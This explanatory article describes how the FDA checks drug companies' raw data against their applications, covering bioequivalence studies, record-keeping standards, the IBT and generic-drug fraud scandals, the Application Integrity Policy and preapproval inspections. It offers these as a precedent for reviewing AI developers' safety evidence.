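# FDA inspection of raw data as a precedent for reviewing AI safety evidence

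## What are raw data, and who holds them?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. It usually does not run the studies behind those decisions. The company seeking approval pays for them, chooses who carries them out and submits the results. FDA inspectors may then visit the factory, laboratory or clinic and compare the figures in the application with the raw data, meaning the first recording of each observation, such as the file an instrument wrote or a nurse's note in a patient's chart. AI developers also test their own products and write up the results, so the FDA's practice is an obvious precedent for anyone judging AI safety evidence.

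### Applications and the firms behind them

A company with a new drug files a new drug application, which relies mainly on clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. A company that wants to copy an existing drug files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). It relies on the original product, which the FDA calls the reference listed drug, instead of repeating the trials, and must show, among other things, that its copy is bioequivalent. Under the legal definition in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), two products are bioequivalent if the body absorbs them at rates and to extents that do not differ significantly when they are given at the same dose under similar conditions. "Sponsor" and "applicant" both mean the company that runs or pays for the studies and asks for approval.

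In the usual bioequivalence study, healthy volunteers take the copy and the original drug in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. For each dose, staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples from each volunteer, including one before the dose, and a laboratory measures the drug concentration in each sample. Plotting these concentrations over time gives a peak concentration (Cmax) and an area under the curve (AUC), which measures total exposure. Statisticians then calculate the geometric mean ratio of the copy to the original across volunteers, with a 90 percent confidence interval. The copy normally passes if the whole interval lies between 80.00 and 125.00 percent for both measures. These limits are equally far from 100 percent on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis. Different methods apply to drugs whose blood levels vary a lot within the same person from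 one dose to the next, and to drugs for which a small change in dose is dangerous.

The range applies to the confidence interval. It does not allow a generic to contain a fifth less drug, though people sometimes read it that way. The FDA guidance separately recommends that the drug content of the two batches differ by no more than 5 percent. The cut-off is strict, so an interval that starts at 79.98 percent fails. In a marginal study, altering a few recorded concentrations can therefore turn a failure into an approval.

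Many applicants hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run the clinic, analyse the blood, or both. In its instructions to inspectors, FDA (2021) uses "sponsor" for any firm that has taken on a sponsor's obligations in writing. *Data Integrity for In Vivo Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Studies* (2024), an FDA draft guidance, still holds the applicant ultimately responsible for the data, even when a contractor did all the testing. The applicant may therefore be responsible for data whose original records it has never held.

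### From a blood sample to an application

Take a single figure: the amount of drug in the blood of volunteer 14, two hours after she swallowed the generic tablet.

The raw data begin in the clinic, where a nurse draws the blood and writes the time in the volunteer's chart, which the clinic keeps. The FDA wants the actual clock time. If the nurse writes the planned time instead, the concentration is plotted at the wrong time, and nobody who handles the data later can tell. Chart entries that look trivial can also decide whether a volunteer's measurements count. For an ordinary fast-release tablet, the statisticians leave out a volunteer's data if she vomits within twice the typical time to peak concentration. They can also leave out her data if a mouth check found the tablet unswallowed, provided the study plan foresaw the case. An odd-looking result is not by itself a reason to exclude anyone.

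Clinic staff next copy the entries the study plan asks for onto a case report form, on paper or on a screen. The form goes to the sponsor or the CRO, and the chart stays at the clinic. Copying can introduce errors, and the form leaves out anything it has no box for.

The blood travels frozen to an analytical laboratory, ideally with a temperature logger in the box. There an instrument separates the drug from the rest of the sample and draws a chromatogram, a trace on which the drug shows up as a peak. Software puts a baseline under the peak, measures the area and converts it to a concentration by comparison with samples of known strength. The laboratory holds the instrument file, which is the raw data for the figure and also where a person has the most room to intervene. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains, for factory laboratories, that an analyst can shift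 the baseline and reprocess the trace to make the peak smaller or larger (CGMP is current good manufacturing practice). An analyst can also abort a run or analyse the sample again. An audit trail, the automatic log of who created, changed or deleted an electronic record and when, should show all of this, provided it has not been switched off. The laboratory passes on only the value it settles on. In the 2024 draft the FDA recommends that laboratories set written rules in advance for when they will repeat an analysis or redraw a peak, and it rates steps where people choose what to record, report or keep as riskier than automated ones.

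The CRO or the sponsor then combines the clinic's and the laboratory's data in a dataset with one row per sample, giving the volunteer, study period, treatment, time and concentration. At this stage someone can swap a treatment code, lose a volunteer's data, or carry over an outdated value. Statisticians compute the ratios and intervals from the dataset, the study report tabulates and explains them, and the applicant puts the main results in the application's summaries. By then volunteer 14's two-hour figure no longer appears on its own, only as part of an average. The sponsor holds the dataset, the report and the application, while the original records remain at the clinic and the laboratory, possibly on another continent.

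FDA reviewers receive more than the summary. In its guidance, the FDA asks applicants for the individual concentrations and sampling times by volunteer, period and treatment, and for the data of every volunteer, with possible outliers flagged. Applicants must also submit all bioequivalence studies they ran on the same formulation, including pilot and failed studies. Reviewers can recompute the confidence interval from the individual data and look for patterns that real volunteers would be unlikely to produce. In the talk *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, Ren (2026), a deputy division director in the FDA's generic drug office, mentions curves that are too alike from one volunteer to the next, and questionable repeat analyses. In one case, which Ren illustrates with hypothetical numbers, reports on the same study gave different concentrations for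 the same volunteer, and the study failed when the values were corrected.

Checking detailed data is a stronger test than reading a summary, but the sponsor or its contractor prepared the rows as well as the averages. A reviewer who recalculates can confirm that the average follows from the rows, and may notice that the rows look strange. Recalculation cannot show whether a row matches the peak the instrument recorded, or whether the laboratory ran the sample three times and sent the most convenient result. Nor can it reveal a failed study that the applicant was required to submit but left out, since the applicant would be unlikely to include a dataset for it. Someone has to look at the original records and the records around them to find these problems, which is why the FDA distinguishes factual integrity (the figure matches a record) from contextual integrity (the surrounding records support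 it and show no unreported failures).

### What the FDA expects of an original record

The FDA's shorthand for a sound record is ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Ren explains each term. Attributable means that the record can be traced to the person who made it, so a login shared by four analysts breaks the rule even if every entry is true. Legible means that others can read and understand it. Contemporaneous means recorded as the work is done, so the FDA does not allow an analyst to write readings on scrap paper, copy them into a notebook later and throw the paper away. Original means the first recording or a verified true copy. Accurate means truthful and free from errors.

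The word "original" is hardest to apply to records from modern instruments. If a balance's only record is a printed slip, the laboratory must keep the slip or a true copy. For an infrared spectrometer, the laboratory must keep the electronic file, because an analyst can use it to reprocess the measurement, which a printout doesn't allow. A printout may also omit the part of the spectrum that shows a contaminant. The laboratory must also keep the metadata, which is the information needed to interpret a value. For example, the number 23 is useless without the unit "mg", and of little use without a record of when it was measured, on which instrument and by whom.

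A laboratory could meet all five ALCOA criteria on ten separate tests and report only the most favorable result, so the FDA's definitions of data integrity also include completeness. In factory records, when the laboratory finds a sound scientific reason to set a result aside, both the result and the investigation that justifies setting it aside stay in the file.

Data integrity also differs from data quality. In the FDA draft, quality concerns whether the data were produced to the applicable standards and can be used for the intended purpose. A laboratory may keep perfect records while using a poor method, and an inspector who confirms that every figure matches its source has not shown that the study answered the right question.

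FDA guidance is advisory, but the 2018 guidance on factories cites binding regulations at most points. The bioequivalence guidance has less force because the FDA website still listed it as a draft in April 2026, two years after its publication.

### Inspections and their results

A preapproval inspection covers a manufacturing or testing site that a company has named in a pending application. Another programme, bioresearch monitoring (BIMO), covers the conduct of studies. Its inspectors visit clinics, CROs, sponsors, animal laboratories and the ethics boards that oversee trials. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) describes BIMO visits in support of a particular application, periodic visits to sites with ongoing work, and visits that follow a complaint or a required report. For one generic application, inspectors may visit both the factory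 that makes the tablets and the laboratory that measured the drug in blood. A for-cause inspection responds to a specific suspicion and can take place at a factory or a study site. Reviewers of generic applications may ask for one when the submitted data look wrong.

The FDA usually calls ahead before a preapproval inspection so that the right people and records are there. It usually gives no notice before a for-cause or routine inspection of a domestic drug factory. It generally announces bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) inspections, but may arrive unannounced if it thinks notice could affect what inspectors find.

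At the end of the inspection, the inspector discusses the findings with management and, if there are any objectionable conditions, hands over a Form FDA 483, a written list of observations. The list comes from the inspector and is not the agency's final judgment. The FDA notes that the site may have other objectionable conditions that are not on the list. The firm has no legal duty to reply, but if it does so within 15 US business days, the agency will generally have the reply before it decides on further action.

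The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes and publishes the result:

- No Action Indicated: the inspectors observed nothing objectionable.
- Voluntary Action Indicated: they did find objectionable conditions or practices, and the firm can correct these on its own.
- Official Action Indicated: the site is in an unacceptable state and FDA staff recommend regulatory or administrative action.

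"No action" is a statement about what the inspectors looked at. Some inspections cover a whole establishment and others only part of its operations.

### The legal right to see the records

The FDA's inspection authority comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as section 374 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Inspectors who show credentials and a written notice may enter a drug factory at reasonable times and examine everything in it that bears on a violation, including records, files and processes. The law excludes financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and any research data that drug regulations do not make subject to reporting or inspection. The FDA may also require a firm to send records before a visit or in place of one, at the firm's expense, but must explain why it is requesting them.

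The original wording of the FDA's inspection law refers to places that make, pack or hold products. In December 2022 Congress added a paragraph on studies. It names sponsors, their contractors, ethics boards and anyone else who conducts a relevant study, and it covers records of how they ran the study, what they found and how they analysed it. They must let inspectors copy these records and access any electronic system that holds, processes, analyses or transfers them. Inspectors may also examine the equipment and procedures that produced the data. Trade secrets keep their existing protection against disclosure. Congress called the paragraph a clarification and said it must not be read to imply that the FDA lacked this power before.

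A firm that refuses entry, or refuses to let inspectors see or copy records they are entitled to, commits a prohibited act and faces penalties. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains that, since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated if the owner of the place that made or held it delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. The company then may not lawfully ship the drug, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. Delay includes leaving an investigator in a conference room without the documents for an unreasonable time. The FDA accepts reasonable explanations, such as a very large volume of records or an unfinished translation.

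That sanction works better against a factory than against a laboratory that only measures blood samples and has no product to lose. The more effective threat to such a laboratory is probably that the FDA will not accept its studies. Ren describes a CRO whose data the agency judged unreliable after an inspection. Applicants had to repeat their studies elsewhere, including studies supporting generics that were already approved.

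### The counterpart in AI

An AI developer's evidence passes through a similar chain. The first record of a test run is the transcript, which contains the model's full input and output, including its tool calls (its uses of other software, such as a web browser). People or other programs score the transcripts, and the scores go into tables. Some of those tables go into a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model and that includes summaries of its safety tests. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both documents are closer to the study report than to the instrument file, and the developer decides what from the transcripts goes into them. May a reviewer accept the developer's summary, or must an outsider first compare it with the transcripts?

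## Why did the FDA start checking raw data?

Until the mid-1970s, FDA reviewers read companies' reports of safety studies and judged whether the methods and results were sound, but they rarely looked at the records behind the reports. Sherwin Gardner, then the agency's acting head, described this practice to senators in March 1977 and said the agency had assumed that the evidence it received reflected good professional science (US Senate Subcommittee on Health and Scientific Research, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977). The FDA abandoned that assumption after a series of false animal tests. A second scandal, over generic drugs between 1988 and 1992, showed that a company could also deceive the FDA about which product it had tested.

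### Animal tests at Searle and Industrial Bio-Test

The FDA first found serious problems when it inspected research laboratories in 1975 and 1976. One case concerned the drug company G.D. Searle, where the FDA's commissioner sent a special team. By March 1977, the agency had referred the case to federal prosecutors and recommended a grand jury inquiry, but the Justice Department was still considering the matter.

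The FDA spoke much more openly about Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory in Illinois that tested chemicals on animals for other firms. Rosner and Markowitz, in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (2023), put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of all those done in private US laboratories.

In June 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA veterinarian, and two colleagues went to IBT to examine the records of a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug the FDA had approved three months earlier under the brand name Naprosyn. The manufacturer, Syntex, had submitted IBT's report on the study, which was apparently the only long-term cancer study of the drug. The inspectors could not be sure which animals were which. Original records were missing, tissue had been examined carelessly, and IBT had not told Syntex about some of the tumours, so the FDA hadn't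 heard about them either.

In 1981 a federal grand jury charged IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, and three of his colleagues with fraud. In the indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the jurors alleged that IBT had reported blood and urine results from the end of the naproxen study when nobody had done the tests. They also alleged that IBT had misreported a study of triclocarban (TCC), an antibacterial ingredient of deodorant soaps. IBT had reported on 480 rats that had supposedly been in the study for 24 months. According to the jurors, it had used many more rats, left many deaths out of the mortality table, and mixed in animals from a separate group of 250, some of which had been in the study for much less time. They further alleged that IBT's own pathologist had seen toxic effects in the testes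 of rats on the lowest dose, but that IBT had reported he found no difference from untreated rats. Rosner and Markowitz record that the affair ended in convictions.

A reviewer at a desk could hardly have noticed any of this. In a table, an invented blood value looks the same as a measured one, and a rat that joined the study late looks the same as one that was there from the start. The evidence was in the laboratory's own files. Gross told the Senate subcommittee that even after meetings with IBT, he could not work out from the records how many animals had been in the TCC study.

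Careful reading sometimes raised suspicion. IBT's preliminary and final reports on Virazole, an antiviral drug, gave different numbers of deaths in the first six months, although the figures should have been the same. The discrepancy was a reason to examine the records, but it did not show which figure was right. For another drug, isoprinosine, Gross had already compared the report with the internal records and concluded that IBT had understated the number of tumours, but his superiors had not yet reached a conclusion.

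IBT's staff apparently knew about some of the problems before the FDA did. According to the grand jury, an internal audit in April 1976 showed that two cancer studies of pesticides in mice were false, and the defendants hid the result from the client until July 1977. IBT had reported that the mice ate the test chemical for 18 months, but the jurors alleged that the studies had run for only 14.

### A drug the FDA could not quickly withdraw

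The FDA concluded that the naproxen study was worthless, and Gardner agreed that the agency would not have approved the drug had it known this. But Syntex kept selling it. The law required the FDA to withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, even an unintentional one, but the company could first ask for a hearing and keep selling the drug until the process ended. The FDA published its notice of the opportunity for a hearing in October 1976. Five months later, its officials could not tell the senators when the case would end.

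Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, explained that doubt about safety keeps a drug off the market before approval, but after approval the government has to make the case against it. Greater doubt about safety is not in itself a ground for withdrawal. Syntex had begun a new rat study, but the results were not due until late 1978. The FDA's chief counsel agreed with Senator Edward Kennedy that a company in this position had every incentive to drag out the proceedings.

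The FDA also had trouble finding out how many other products depended on IBT's work. It asked for a list of every study the laboratory had done. IBT replied, on its lawyers' advice, that it could disclose only studies its clients had already submitted to the government, and it asked the clients one by one which those were. Seven letters covering about 15 companies arrived in six weeks, and Gardner complained that he still had no idea what fraction of the total they represented. The FDA's lawyers believed they had no power to demand the list. After Kennedy offered a subpoena, Gardner gave IBT one week to list every study since January 1967.

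### Rules for laboratories, and inspectors to check them

Congress paid for a larger inspection force. The bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) programme began in July 1976, with 606 posts and $16.4 million for its first year. It covered human trials, animal studies and research on food additives. The FDA counted between 450 and 500 toxicology laboratories that sent it important data, and planned to inspect each one at least once every two years. It decided to include foreign laboratories too, although it had no clear authority to inspect them.

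In November 1976 the FDA also proposed the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules for animal and other non-human safety studies. The rules took effect in June 1979, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history from RQA, a professional association for research quality. They require laboratories to keep their raw data and to have the work checked by a quality assurance unit separate from the people running the study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed similar standards for tests of pesticides and toxic chemicals after hearing of the allegations against IBT, and later announced the standards in a press release.

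Some laboratories objected at the public hearings on the FDA's draft. They asked whether voluntary guidelines would be enough, whether the benefits of the new units would justify their cost, and whether universities should have to comply. Early inspections partly supported their objections. The first 12 reports from a pilot programme of about 40 laboratories covered nine laboratories that needed no regulatory action and three with problems they could correct voluntarily. Gardner thought commercial safety testing might be in better shape than the FDA had feared.

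Gross disagreed with how the agency was counting. He argued that a doctor who suspected an occupational disease among miners would examine miners, not a random sample of the population. He also doubted that new inspectors could learn much about investigation in a two-week course. His strongest point was that a large contract laboratory does far more studies than most manufacturers, so the share of laboratories that pass inspection is a poor measure of the share of studies that are sound. IBT's size supports this point. One failure among 40 laboratories would look reassuring, even if the laboratory that failed had done more than a third of the tests.

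### How the generic-drug inquiry began

The second scandal involved makers of generic drugs, which are copies of existing drugs. A 1984 law had created an easier route to approval for generics, and the first company to get a copy approved could expect to take most of the market. Getting through FDA review a few weeks sooner could therefore be worth a lot of money.

In an oral history interview (FDA, 2001), James Ritz, who investigated staff misconduct for the FDA and later joined the task force on generic drugs, described how the inquiry began. He spoke from memory and had learned some of it second-hand. He said a senior figure at Mylan, a large generic manufacturer, had information that an FDA reviewer was too close to a competitor and might be taking payments. An intermediary took this to the agency, but nobody acted on it, and the people behind the complaint went to Congress. Lachman Consultants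 has published the memories of a former FDA official who dealt with the congressional investigators. He recalls that an unnamed company had hired a private investigator to search a suspect's rubbish, which produced the first evidence against an FDA employee.

A House of Representatives subcommittee under John Dingell opened its investigation in July 1988. Prosecutors found that executives had been paying the chemists who reviewed their applications. The Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs* reported in January 1990 that Dilip Shah, the former president of Quad Pharmaceuticals, had pleaded guilty to paying three reviewers, Charles Chang, David Brancato and Walter Kletch, a total of $32,000. Ashok Patel, a founder of Quad's parent company Par, had admitted paying Chang and Brancato $3,500. The judge fined Quad $250,000 and Par $150,000, plus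 $200 each in court charges. Shah and Patel received suspended prison sentences and were fined $250,000 and $150,000 respectively.

The reviewers could help a company without changing its application. The FDA was supposed to take applications in the order they arrived. Chang and others, according to Ritz, changed the order and gave favoured companies' applications to fast reviewers and their competitors' to slow ones. Nothing in an application would show this. To detect it, someone would have to compare the date each application arrived with the date a reviewer picked it up, which is roughly what the disappointed competitors had done from outside.

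The FDA later reported that every applicant that had made illegal payments to FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data. These were separate offences, since a company could have paid for faster review without inventing data.

### What Vitarine, Par and Bolar did

Vitarine, a New York manufacturer, wanted approval for its copy of Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug made by SmithKline. For the bioequivalence study, it gave the contract laboratory Dyazide in Vitarine capsules. The volunteers took the same drug twice, so it reached the blood in much the same way each time.

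The deception was very hard to find by checking data, because the data could all be genuine. The nurses could have drawn the blood on time, and the instruments could have measured it correctly. An inspector might trace every concentration in the application back to its chromatogram and find a perfect match. The false statement was about what was in the capsule, so the evidence was the capsule itself or the records of how Vitarine had made it. In the event Vitarine admitted the fraud and recalled the drug in June 1989. Its president claimed, in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*, that much of the FDA's evidence came from the company's own investigation. (Lachman's former official remembers Bolar as the company that filled capsules with Dyazide, but the reports from 1989 name Vitarine.)

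On 6 July 1989 an FDA inspector asked Par for a sample from the batch it had used to test its generic version of Maxzide, another blood-pressure drug. R. K. Patel, a founder and senior vice-president, deceived the inspector by handing over tablets from current production instead. Another Par official saw him do it. The company told the FDA about the switch on 21 July and recalled the drug three days later.

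Citeline's *PAR's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*, a trade report from that summer, includes two theories about Patel's motive. Dingell suspected that the test batch was disguised brand-name Maxzide. The FDA suggested that Patel might have been hiding a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. In either case, the application described a different product from the one the volunteers had taken, and only tablets left over from the test batch could prove it.

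Inspectors caught another Par falsehood by comparing two sets of records. The batch record for a muscle relaxant, Orphengesic, described a run of 50,000 tablets, but the raw material records showed that Par had used only enough for 25,000. Par told the FDA that someone might have falsified the batch record to hide that the company had cut the run in half. Reviewers could not have found the discrepancy in the application, because it agreed with the batch record. Inspectors could find it in the stock records, probably because whoever changed the batch record had not thought to change those too. Patel seems to have understood that stock records could expose a false batch record. Dingell reported that, when a similar discrepancy arose with an antidepressant during an inspection, Patel told employees to falsify the inventory card, and they refused.

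In 1982 Bolar, one of the largest generic manufacturers, sent four batches of tablets to Pharmakinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, for a study of Bolar's copy of Mellaril, a psychiatric drug. Staff looked at the tablets and suspected that they were Mellaril itself, so the laboratory refused to run the study and wrote to Bolar. Bolar then sent other tablets, which looked legitimate, and the FDA approved the generic after the tests. The FDA discovered the letter only during its investigation seven years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. The application had contained a study of tablets that seemed genuine, so a reviewer had no reason to suspect that the laboratory had rejected an earlier set.

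Ritz recalled that Bolar played the same trick on the FDA, handing over the brand-name drug when the agency asked for a sample of the generic, though he could not remember which product it was. He also described companies keeping two sets of production records, one for inspectors and one showing what the factory had actually done. If tablets crumbled in the press, some companies ground them up, added more binder and pressed them again, even though changing the recipe required a new study.

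By September 1991, the FDA had found that four of its employees had taken illegal payments and that eleven generic drug companies had submitted false data.

### Inspections, retained samples and debarment

The FDA first sent inspectors to more companies. By August 1989 it was examining 11 generic firms that it suspected of problems, and it then added 20 leading manufacturers that it did not suspect. Ritz said that investigators found problems at all 30 or so of the big companies, though he could not say whether there was fraud at each one. The agency also came to inspect more factories before approving their products. Dingell doubted that a routine inspection would have uncovered Par's fraud and credited a special investigation.

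Retained samples deal more directly with what Vitarine did. FDA regulations now require the site that runs a bioequivalence study to keep samples of both the generic and the brand-name drug. The site takes them from the supply it received for the study and does not send them back to the sponsor. An inspector can have them analysed years later. The two drugs share an active ingredient but usually differ in some inactive ones, so the analysis can show which drug the volunteers received.

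Punishing the people involved was harder. In 1991 the FDA had no express power to ban a dishonest company or executive from the approval process, and a bill to grant it had failed in the previous Congress. The Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 created that power, called debarment. After a conviction for a crime connected with drug approval, the FDA could bar a company from submitting applications or a person from working for drug companies. A company that knowingly hired a debarred person put its own applications at risk. Ritz considered the law important but thought that when he retired in 1999, the agency still had no reliable way to check whom companies employed.

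### The Application Integrity Policy, step by step

Debarment depends on a criminal conviction, which may take years, so the FDA needed a way to handle a suspect company's applications in the meantime. In September 1991, it published *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy*, now known as the Application Integrity Policy. The procedure normally runs as follows, though the company may begin its own audit while the FDA is still investigating.

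1. **Wrongful act.** The FDA finds evidence of false data, untrue statements, bribes or illegal payments. It does not need a conviction or proof of intent. It does need a pattern or practice that raises a significant question about whether the company's data are reliable, and a pattern of careless errors can be enough.
2. **Suspended review.** The agency generally stops its scientific review of the pending applications in question. These may include applications in which nobody has yet found anything wrong. The company has no right to a hearing first.
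3. **Validity assessment.** Investigators examine whether the data in each application are reliable. If an application contains fraudulent data, the FDA will ordinarily refuse it, or start withdrawing the approval. The company cannot rescue the application by sending in better data. It must file a new one, identify what was false in the old one, and have its most senior responsible official certify the new one as true.
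4. **Outside audit.** The company removes everyone who may have been involved from authority over FDA matters. It then reviews its own work with the help of qualified outside consultants, whose reports go to the FDA at the same time as to the company. The FDA still carries out its own checks, partly because a consultant in an earlier case had missed false statements.
5. **Corrective plan.** The chief executive or another top official signs a commitment to prevent further wrongdoing, usually in a consent decree or agreement.
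6. **Readmission.** Inspectors return and look for positive evidence that the data are reliable and that the plan is working. The FDA may also ask for new tests of products already on sale. Once it is satisfied, the scientific review can resume. There is no fixed timetable.

The policy shifts the burden of proof to the company. Normally a reviewer who doubts a figure has to find a specific fault with it. Once the FDA has applied the policy, the company has to show that its data are worth reviewing, and it loses money while it tries. The FDA justified extending this to a company's other applications by noting that, in most cases where it had found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it went on to find more in others.

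The shift is less complete for drugs already on the market. To withdraw one, the FDA still has to follow the statutory procedure, which includes an opportunity for a hearing. That opportunity kept naproxen on sale in 1977. The FDA can ask for recalls and new tests, but the policy is an instruction to the agency's managers and imposes no legal duty on anyone. The managers may also continue to review an important new treatment, such as an AIDS drug, while they check its data.

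Companies and trade associations criticised the draft for different reasons. One objected that suspending all of a company's applications amounted to debarment, which Congress had not then authorised. The FDA replied that it was delaying a decision and had not ruled out approval. That was legally correct, but a long delay may cost a generic company racing to be first as much as a refusal would. Another critic thought the policy far too mild and wanted the FDA to refuse all future applications from repeat offenders.

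A third objection, harder to answer, was that a company that found fraud in its own files might keep quiet if it thought the FDA was unlikely to discover it. By confessing, the company would risk losing its approvals and having its other applications frozen. The FDA agreed that incentives for disclosure mattered but declined to address them in the policy. It also would not promise a general exception for companies that cooperated, although cooperation was likely to help them restore their credibility. Par's behaviour suggests the critic was right to worry. Citeline reported that an executive vice-president knew of the switched sample on the day it happened, and that the FDA heard about it 15 days later, during a special investigation.

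Sponsors also asked the FDA to spare them when a contractor had falsified data without their knowledge. The agency promised only to consider whether the sponsor knew or should have known, and whether the same contractor had supplied data for other applications. The IBT case had made the second question hard to ignore. The FDA later used the policy against Ranbaxy, an Indian generic manufacturer.

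### "No evidence of harm"

Government officials said in 1989 that they had no evidence that the affair had made generics unsafe or ineffective. They told the Los Angeles Times that the version of Mellaril Bolar was selling was safe, effective, and identical to the original. Vitarine's president said much the same about his company's products, and Lachman's former official later recalled no apparent threat to public health.

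The claim was useful to patients, who might otherwise have stopped taking medicines they needed. It had some basis for Bolar's drug, because the contract laboratory later tested what appeared to be the real generic. A drug can still be good even if its paperwork is false. Naproxen, for example, is still sold, although the FDA rejected its key study in 1976.

The claim meant much less for other products. Vitarine's study had compared Dyazide with Dyazide, so it gave no information about Vitarine's own capsules. Patients might not have noticed a problem either. If a blood-pressure capsule releases too little of its drug, the patient's blood pressure stays high, which also happens to many people on good medicine, and the doctor will probably raise the dose without suspecting the manufacturer. A lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that nobody was injured. Ritz also said that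 some heart drugs have such a small margin between too little and too much that a company could make them useless or toxic by changing the recipe without a new study.

Crout had been more careful about naproxen in 1977. Gross thought that Syntex's reconstruction of the rat study, with a few added assumptions, showed a borderline link with tumours. He calculated a significance level of 0.078, slightly above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Crout would not say on that basis that the drug caused cancer, but he would not call it proven safe either. He said the FDA did not know, and the law required the manufacturer to prove safety before selling the drug. By that standard, the lack of known injuries could not excuse the generic companies, which had obtained their approvals by claiming to have done the tests. The 1991 policy allows the FDA to request new tests when a drug is hard to make or has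 a narrow range of safe doses, even if nobody has reported an injury.

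## How are manufacturing data checked?

The FDA checks manufacturing data mainly through preapproval inspections. Inspectors follow the instructions in compliance program 7346.832. The current edition, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), has been in force since 10 August 2026. Inspectors must determine whether the site can make the drug as the application describes, and whether the data it supplied are accurate and complete.

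### Deciding whether to visit

The FDA visits only some of the sites named in an application. When an application arrives, the agency forms a team of reviewers for the active ingredient, the finished product and the manufacturing process, plus the person who would lead an inspection. The manufacturing reviewers normally have 60 days to ask for a visit or make a recommendation without one. The team considers the site's inspection history, recalls and complaints, whether it has made this kind of product before, and how difficult the drug is to make. The FDA may also visit a site to confirm that the data are reliable.

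Under the FDA's decision chart, staff send inspectors to a site only if they don't already know enough about it and couldn't learn the rest remotely. To learn more remotely, they can ask a trusted foreign regulator for its inspection reports, demand records from the firm under section 704, or hold a "remote interactive evaluation", in which people at the site show them around by live video and share their screens. The firm may decline the evaluation. The previous edition, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2022), already included remote tools, but the 2026 revision puts more weight on deciding quickly whether a visit is needed.

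A remote assessment probably works better for confirming a figure than for finding one the firm left out. The firm selects and sends the files, and the FDA can only request records that it knows or guesses exist. An inspector at the laboratory can ask to see whatever the analyst ran just before and after the reported test. The FDA does not count a remote assessment as an inspection, and its inspectors may ask for the same records again if they visit later.

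### The four objectives and the briefing

Inspectors have four objectives, though they do not cover every part of them on every visit.

| Objective | What inspectors check | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness for commercial manufacturing | Whether the site can control full-scale production | Handling of problems during development, and the proposed production process: every visit. Sampling, contamination controls and complaint procedures: depending on risk |
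| Conformance to application | Whether the recipe, equipment, test methods and batch records match the application | Every visit |
| Data integrity audit | Whether the raw data support the reported figures | Every visit, in more depth if problems appear |
| Commitment to quality in pharmaceutical development | Whether managers support and oversee sound development work | First visit, then periodically, and after major changes in the quality system, management or corporate structure |

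The FDA uses what it learns about a firm's commitment to quality mostly as background for later decisions. Inspectors may cite a firm for weak commitment only if they can link it to a breach of the manufacturing rules.

Before an inspection, a manufacturing reviewer collects the whole review team's concerns and sends them to the inspectors in writing, with advice on how to pursue them on site. The lead inspector reads the manufacturing part of the application and the observations from earlier inspections, and can ask the reviewers which data tables they doubt. Afterwards, the inspectors must address the team's concerns with specific data in their report. The inspectors can open the instrument files, which the reviewers cannot, but they don't have time to read them all, so they rely on the reviewers to identify the figures the approval depends on.

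If inspectors need to see the product being made, the FDA tells the site in advance. For a new drug, it aims to give at least 60 days' notice, though it reserves the right to come at any time. Sixty days is long enough for a site to alter its paper records, which is one reason to prefer electronic records with a log of every change.

### Comparing the filed tables with the raw data

Inspectors compare the factory's batch records with the application, checking the batch size, the equipment and the supplier of the active ingredient. They take particular care over the biobatch, the batch that supplied the tablets for the bioequivalence study. Shipping records, equipment logs and stock records can show whether the firm made the biobatch as described. Comparing these records should catch a false batch record like the one for Par's muscle relaxant. The FDA also tells inspectors to look for differences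 in colour, shape or embossing between the study tablets and the retained samples, which could reveal a switch like Vitarine's.

For the data integrity audit, inspectors may check the most important data sets or a random selection instead of every table. The FDA recommends checking results on stability (whether the drug stays within its limits until it expires), dissolution (how fast a tablet releases the drug), content uniformity (how much the dose varies from tablet to tablet) and impurities in the active ingredient.

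The FDA sets no minimum number of data sets for inspectors to check, though the number greatly affects their chance of finding a problem. Suppose one data set in ten contains a hidden failed test. An inspector who opens 20 at random, and recognises every hidden failure in them, has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one data set in a hundred contains a hidden failure, the chance falls to 18 percent. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread falsification, but an inspector looking for a single altered result needs a hint about where to look.

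The inspector then compares the filed table with the chromatograms, spectra and analysts' notebooks. Each figure in the table should trace back to a raw record, and the firm should be able to justify omitting any relevant result. The firm must also explain any gap in an instrument's sequence of injections.

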